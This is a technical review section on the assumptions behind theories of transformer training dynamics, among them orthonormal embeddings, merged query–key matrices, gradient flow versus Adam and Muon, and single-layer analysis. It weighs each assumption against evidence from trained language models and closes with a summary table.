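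## Which assumptions hold in transformers as they are actually trained

All the theorems so far simplify the network, the optimizer or the data. Some simplifications only make a proof easier, and experiments without them give much the same result. But merging the query and key matrices, replacing Adam with gradient descent, and studying a single layer can each change what the network learns.

### Fixed embeddings at right angles

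The relation between attention logits and MLP weights in *JoMA* requires orthonormal embeddings, as do the proofs for the word detection and even pairs tasks. Language models have many more tokens than embedding dimensions, so their embeddings can't all be orthogonal.

In an appendix, Tian and colleagues measured the average absolute cosine similarity between columns of the MLP's upper matrix, one for each hidden neuron, in several language models. It stayed far below 1 throughout the training of the Pythia models and was also low in the released versions of OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B. These columns are not token embeddings, so the check bears on the higher layers, where hidden neurons take the place of tokens. A low average is unsurprising, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012, and it can hide a few pairs that overlap strongly. The same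 caution applies to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, which reports average angles near 90° for 3,000 facts in five feed-forward layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct.

The bound quoted earlier implies that 50,000 vectors fit into 4,096 dimensions with overlaps of at most about 0.15. Much smaller overlaps can still matter, because their effects on a token's MLP weight add up. If n other tokens have gradient signals of equal size and the embeddings are random vectors in d dimensions, the interference is about √(n/d) times the token's own signal. With 1,000 other tokens and 4,096 dimensions, it is about half the token's own signal. The relation should therefore be most accurate when only a few tokens carry a strong signal.

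Training the embeddings makes some of them overlap on purpose. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, study a one-layer classifier with a fixed output vector v. They train the token embeddings E_s and the embedding p of a classification token, so that the attention logit of token s is p · E_s. After one gradient step of size η from random embeddings,

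E_s ≈ E_s(0) + (η/2) α_s v

where α_s is the number of times s occurs in positive sequences, minus the number in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens. Two tokens that both favour the positive label now overlap by about (η²/4) α_s α_s′. The product E_s · v plays the role of the output weight b_s in the minimal model, while p has hardly moved. So the order of learning from the earlier sections survives: the model first learns what each token contributes, and attention follows.

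In their second theorem, the embeddings are frozen after this step and p is trained. If every sequence contains exactly one token that decides the label and p converges in direction, attention selects all the deciding tokens. The theory still depends on near-orthogonality, because for ten sequences of ten tokens the theorem requires more than 10⁸⁹ dimensions, and in so many dimensions the random parts of the embeddings are almost exactly at right angles.

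The experiments are more convincing. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters on film and business reviews, after removing very common function words and rare tokens. E_s · v tracked how much more often a token occurred in positive reviews than in negative ones, and p · E_s tracked the absolute value of that difference. A two-layer version with a residual connection and normalization gave similar results.

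### Merged query and key matrices

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, call merging the query and key matrices "the convention of most theoretical studies". The practice remains common. For example, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) merges the two matrices, drops the softmax and sets the value matrix to the identity.

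Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, show that merging the key and query matrices into a single matrix W affects which attention pattern training approaches. They hold the output layer fixed and train only attention, partly because a trained output layer could reach zero loss without help from attention. Many different matrices W can then select the right token in every sequence, and they study which of these training approaches.

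With a merged W, gradient descent converges in direction, under suitable conditions, to the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) for which the selected token's logit exceeds all others by at least 1. With separate matrices, the minimized norm is instead the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which favours matrices of low rank. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove the nuclear-norm result for the best solution under a gradually loosened limit on the size of the weights, a common stand-in for training. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves it for gradient flow itself, if the matrices are diagonal or start aligned with the data.

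A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that a neutral token always has logit 0, and that the training data require a logit of at least 1 for three pairs: query 1 with token A, query 1 with token B, and query 2 with token A. Query 2 and token B never occur together. The matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm is

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 |

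A 2×2 matrix of attention logits with three entries of 1 and one of 0 has a nuclear norm of √5 ≈ 2.24. Changing the 0 to 1 gives a rank-one matrix with a nuclear norm of 2, the lowest possible for any value of that entry. Training separate key and query matrices favors a low nuclear norm, so it extends the preference for B to a query that never appeared with B. In *JoMA* and *Scan and Snap*, where every logit is a free parameter, the fourth logit would never change.

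Training the key and query matrices separately, instead of training their product directly, also changes the course of training. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, analyse transformers whose query, key, value and output matrices are all diagonal. Each diagonal entry of a product such as W_K W_Qᵀ is then a product uv of two trained numbers. If both numbers start at a small value α and the gradient g with respect to uv stays constant, uv grows like α² e^(2gt). For α = 0.001 and two entries with gradients 1 and 0.5, the second entry is only 0.001 when the first reaches 1. If the entries were trained directly with the same gradients, the second would be about 0.5 when the first reached 1.

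In the limit of very small α, training therefore proceeds in stages of length proportional to ln(1/α), and each stage raises the rank of at most one product by at most one. While the value–output product is close to zero, the logits cannot affect the prediction, so that product has to grow first. The proof needs further assumptions about the path of training, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked numerically. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen and colleagues find a first stage of the same kind without diagonal matrices. The embeddings and output projection also condense in a time of order ln(1/ε) for initial weights of size ε.

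Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained vision and language transformers without diagonal matrices or small initial weights. The difference between the trained and initial weights had low rank, and this rank grew gradually. The effect was clearer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares merged and separate weight matrices in linear attention trained on regression tasks. The merged model has two families of fixed points, and its loss drops when the weights escape from one to the other. In the analysis of separate matrices, heads become active one at a time.

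It is less clear how far the preference for low rank goes in a large model. *Q-First* (2026) reports a stable rank of about 48 for query and key matrices in a released language model of width 1,024. A random square matrix of that width has a stable rank of about 256, so training lowers it roughly fivefold. But cutting the matrices down to rank 48 raised the loss by 1.92 bits per byte of text, and even cutting them to rank 512 raised it by 0.15. The small singular values contain information that the model uses, so a theory that keeps only the dominant directions would leave out much of what attention has learned.

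### Gradient flow instead of Adam or Muon

Under gradient flow, a weight with a small gradient learns slowly. Several conclusions about the order of learning depend on this, including Chen and Luo's conclusion that the query and key matrices start learning late. The simplified version of Adam from the earlier section removes this effect because it moves every weight at the same speed.

In the minimal model, it would change the logits according to

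da_i/dt = sign[(y − f)(b_i − f)]

If the output weights are all equal, the logits have no gradient, so neither gradient flow nor sign flow moves them. If the weights differ by a millionth, gradient flow moves the logits at about a millionth of the usual rate, but sign flow moves them at full speed in a direction set by random initial values. Full Adam averages over batches, so fluctuating directions partly cancel. The Pythia models, which were trained with Adam, learned to predict "the" before they learned to predict the right name, so at least this order does not require plain gradient descent.

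*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* tests which weights benefit from Muon, the optimizer that equalizes the singular values of each update. It compares language models of 160 million parameters in which Muon trains some matrices and Adam trains the rest. The table gives the validation loss after 10,000 steps:

| Matrices that Muon trains | Ordinary MLP | Gated MLP |
|---|---|---|
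| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 3.687 |
| Value, output and MLP | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All of the above | 3.565 | 3.513 |

Using Muon only for the query and key matrices gives about 9% of the full improvement, while using it for everything except those two gives about 95%. The optimizer therefore matters most for the matrices that store associations, and any theoretical comparison of how fast attention logits and stored associations grow will depend on the optimizer.

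A calculation with one matrix shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the matrix must store 1,000 facts with orthonormal embeddings, and a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the data, so each of these is 16 times as frequent as each of the others. One gradient step from zero raises the logit of each correct answer above those of the wrong answers in proportion to the fact's frequency. A step large enough to give the frequent facts a probability of 90% leaves the rare ones at about 0.2%. One Muon step brings all the facts to nearly the same probability.

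For simplified Adam, the result depends on the choice of embeddings. If each embedding has a single nonzero entry, all facts are again learned equally. For other orthonormal embeddings, the probability of the worst-learned fact can shrink like K^(−0.3) as the number of facts K grows. Gradient descent and Muon each give the same result for all orthonormal embeddings, because rotating the coordinates does not affect them. Rotation changes Adam's updates, so a proof for Adam that uses one coordinate per token does not carry over to other orthonormal embeddings.

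The same paper tested this on biographical facts about more than 200,000 people, whose frequencies followed a power law. SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon all learned the frequent facts. Muon learned the rare ones faster than Adam, and SGD did worst on them.

SGD can train language models well when batches are small. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) compares SGD with Adam on a fixed budget of 1.3 billion tokens. SGD did poorly with large batches but matched Adam with small ones, if momentum and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each gradient) were set well. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) finds that at very small batch sizes, even SGD without momentum is competitive.

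Smaller batches allow more steps for the same amount of text. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, 1.3 billion tokens give about 2,500 steps at a batch size of 512 and about 79,000 at a batch size of 16. But *Is your batch size the problem?* concludes that no earlier explanation of Adam's advantage directly accounts for how well SGD does with small batches. Adam also outperforms SGD when each step uses the full dataset, so noisy gradients cannot be the whole cause of its advantage. These results make SGD realistic to study, but they compare only the loss, and two models with the same loss can have different attention patterns.

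### One layer, or one layer at a time

Tian and colleagues write that the assumption of stationary gradients in *JoMA* holds if the other layers are frozen, and holds approximately in joint training because weights change gradually. But even with the other layers frozen, the gradient can change during training because it also depends on the layer's own output. In joint training, gradual weight changes also add up over thousands of steps.

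In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett write that earlier theory often replaces the softmax with a linear function or assumes unlimited data, and that no work with softmax attention follows several layers as they train together. Earlier multilayer proofs, such as the one in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, analyze models trained one layer at a time.

The statement about layers is slightly too strong, because the theorem by Boix-Adserà and colleagues allows any number of softmax attention layers to train at once. But the theorem requires diagonal matrices and frozen MLPs, and it doesn't guarantee a low loss.

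Goel and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for any number of attention layers with residual connections. The tokens are independent Gaussian vectors x with covariance Σ, and the target is a linear function of x plus noise. In a very long context, the softmax average for the query x is close to Σ Vᵀ x, where V is the merged query–key matrix, so each layer adds a linear correction to its input. In suitable coordinates, training then amounts to fitting one target matrix with a sum of matrix products, one per layer. After t steps on n tokens of dimension d, the error above the noise level is at most of order e^(−ct) + d⁴ (ln n)/n, and neither the rate c nor the constants depend on the number of layers.

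The theorem concerns a new algorithm, Hera-PSD, which rescales each layer's weights according to the covariance of its inputs. A penalty term keeps the contributions of the earlier layers small, so the last layer always has most of the target left to fit. A single layer could fit the same target. The proof shows that many layers can converge when trained together, but these layers never have to build on one another, which is the main reason for using many layers. The model also has one head per layer and no MLP. All n tokens share one context, and for d = 64 the bound's second term falls below 1 only when n reaches about 700 million, even if the term's constant factor is 1.

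Goel and colleagues trained three-layer models to forecast the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. After 4,096 updates, the test error was 2.22 with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), 1.83 with Muon, 0.27 with Hera-PSD and 0.04 with Hera, a simpler variant for which they prove nothing. Hera-PSD and Hera both ran without the penalty term that the proof for Hera-PSD requires. In this small experiment, the coordinates in which gradient descent takes its steps affected the error more than the choice between AdamW and Muon.

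### Positions, normalization, residual connections and heads

Without position information, a head that gives every token the same query and the same key attends uniformly. With rotary encoding, the logit between positions i and j becomes q · R k, where R is a rotation that depends only on the distance i − j, so the same head can attend to whichever token is a fixed number of positions back.

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) finds heads of this type in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their queries and keys are nearly rank one before rotation. The query and key matrices and the vectors they act on have much higher rank, so the low rank comes from how the matrices and vectors interact. Theories of content-based attention, such as *Scan and Snap*, do not cover these heads, but their account of how a head comes to attend more to informative tokens may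 still be right for other heads.

Normalization changes the equations more directly, because in most current models it rescales the MLP's input to a fixed length. The factor A in the *JoMA* relation then includes the input's length before rescaling, which depends on the logits, so the relation fails for the same reason as with a softmax. Rescaling may also partly explain why attention grows so much more slowly in *Scan and Snap* than in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's model.

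Leaving out the residual connection changes what each layer can learn, because everything the MLP learns, including which word usually follows the current one, then has to pass through the attention average.

A second head can produce behaviour that no single softmax head has. In He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, a prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i), and the model has to predict y for a new input x. In the trained heads, the logit of pair i is proportional to x_i · x, and the output depends only on the labels y_i. In a model with two heads, the proportionality factors have opposite signs. For a small factor γ and inputs that average to zero, the two heads compute approximately

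ȳ + γ (1/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x) and ȳ − γ (1/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

where ȳ is the average label. Subtracting one from the other removes ȳ and leaves the prediction of linear attention. He and colleagues find that the pattern appears early in training and persists.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which one linear head did at least as well on regression tasks as two softmax heads, which supports using linear attention as a model for such tasks. However, He and colleagues report that softmax attention handles prompts longer than those in training much better than linear attention does.

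### Clean data, long sequences and fresh samples

Many of the tasks divide tokens into relevant and irrelevant. Real words fall in between, but this seems to affect the proofs more than the results. In the review experiments by Wu and colleagues, tokens had every degree of association with the label, and those with stronger associations had higher attention logits.

The assumption of very long sequences is harder to defend. In a sequence of T tokens, the frequency of a token with probability P typically has a relative error of 1/√(PT). For T = 2,048, the error is about 10% for a word that makes up 5% of the text and 70% for a word that makes up 0.1%. Most words are rarer than that, so their attention gradients vary strongly from one sequence to the next.

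The assumption of fresh samples holds fairly well for language model pretraining, which uses much of its text only once. For the same reason, theorems about the limit of infinite training time may have little relevance to it. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* hypothesizes that language models train far from convergence because training a larger model on less data makes better use of the same computation. If so, results about the first steps, or about which layer learns first, describe more of what happens in pretraining than results about the max-margin direction that attention approaches in the limit.

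### Whether solvable models isolate real mechanisms

*Context Collapse* makes the case for simplified models. Linear attention has no softmax and, in this work, no MLP, yet its training resembles that of full transformers in several ways: Adam outperforms SGD, the gradient noise is heavy-tailed, and the loss is much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. Researchers can therefore study these difficulties in a small model, with less compute. The gradual rank increase found by Boix-Adserà and colleagues is a stronger example of a simplified model being useful, because they derived it for diagonal matrices and then observed it in ordinary ones.

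Some patterns found in small models do not hold in larger ones. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) trained small character-level models and measured how many dimensions the queries and keys occupy. The difference between the two numbers grew steadily. In GPT-2 small, it rose sharply in the first few percent of training but did not keep growing steadily. Two correlations transferred better. The query–key product had a higher effective rank when the keys occupied more dimensions (correlation 0.91), and attention entropy was higher when that rank was higher (0.55). Three Pythia models showed the same correlations, but the SmolLM2 models did not.

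The objection is that researchers can choose tasks that fit their methods. Zhang and Cao want a transformer to classify points from labelled examples in the prompt. They train a single attention layer to imitate one step of gradient descent on those examples, then apply the trained layer repeatedly to obtain a deep network. The proof is rigorous, and the trained layer performs normalized gradient descent, which differs slightly from the step it was trained to imitate. But the training target already contains an algorithm that solves the task, so the result doesn't show that a deep transformer trained on labels would learn one.

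In other cases, the task makes the coupling between layers unnecessary. Uniform attention solves the word-detection task of Yang and colleagues, and one layer can fit the target that Goel and colleagues use for a model with many layers. A convergence proof for such a task is weak evidence about joint training in general. A simplified model provides better evidence when it predicts something that was not built into the task and that later appears in ordinary models, such as the stepwise growth in rank or the early learning of common word pairs.

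| Assumption | Results that need it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Orthonormal, fixed embeddings | Relation between logits and MLP weights; proofs for word detection and even pairs | MLP output vectors are nearly orthogonal on average. Trained embeddings overlap, but Wu and colleagues still find that tokens' contributions are learned before attention |
| Merged query–key weights | Growth laws in *Scan and Snap* and *JoMA*; most convergence proofs | Changes the result. Separate matrices favour low rank (Tarzanagh and colleagues, Sheen and colleagues) and learn in steps (Boix-Adserà and colleagues) |
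| Gradient flow or plain SGD | Conservation laws; growth rates; orders of learning based on gradient size | Adam and Muon change which associations a model learns quickly. SGD can match Adam's loss with small batches |
| One layer, or one at a time | Nearly all guarantees of low loss | Goel and colleagues prove convergence for many attention layers, but without MLPs and on a task that one layer can solve |
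| No positions | *Scan and Snap*, *JoMA*, word detection | Some heads in large models attend by distance and ignore content |
| Normalization absent or independent of the logits | Exact relation in *JoMA* | Fails in ordinary blocks; rescaling may also change growth rates |
| A single head | Most one-layer proofs | Two softmax heads can combine into linear attention, which one head cannot do (He and colleagues) |
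| Clear token roles | *Scan and Snap*; proofs of token selection | Graded relevance gives similar attention on real reviews |
| Very long sequences | *Scan and Snap*; recall with a noise token; the multilayer guarantee | Inaccurate for rare words at ordinary context lengths |
| Fresh samples | Proofs that use the population loss | Close to pretraining that uses most text once |
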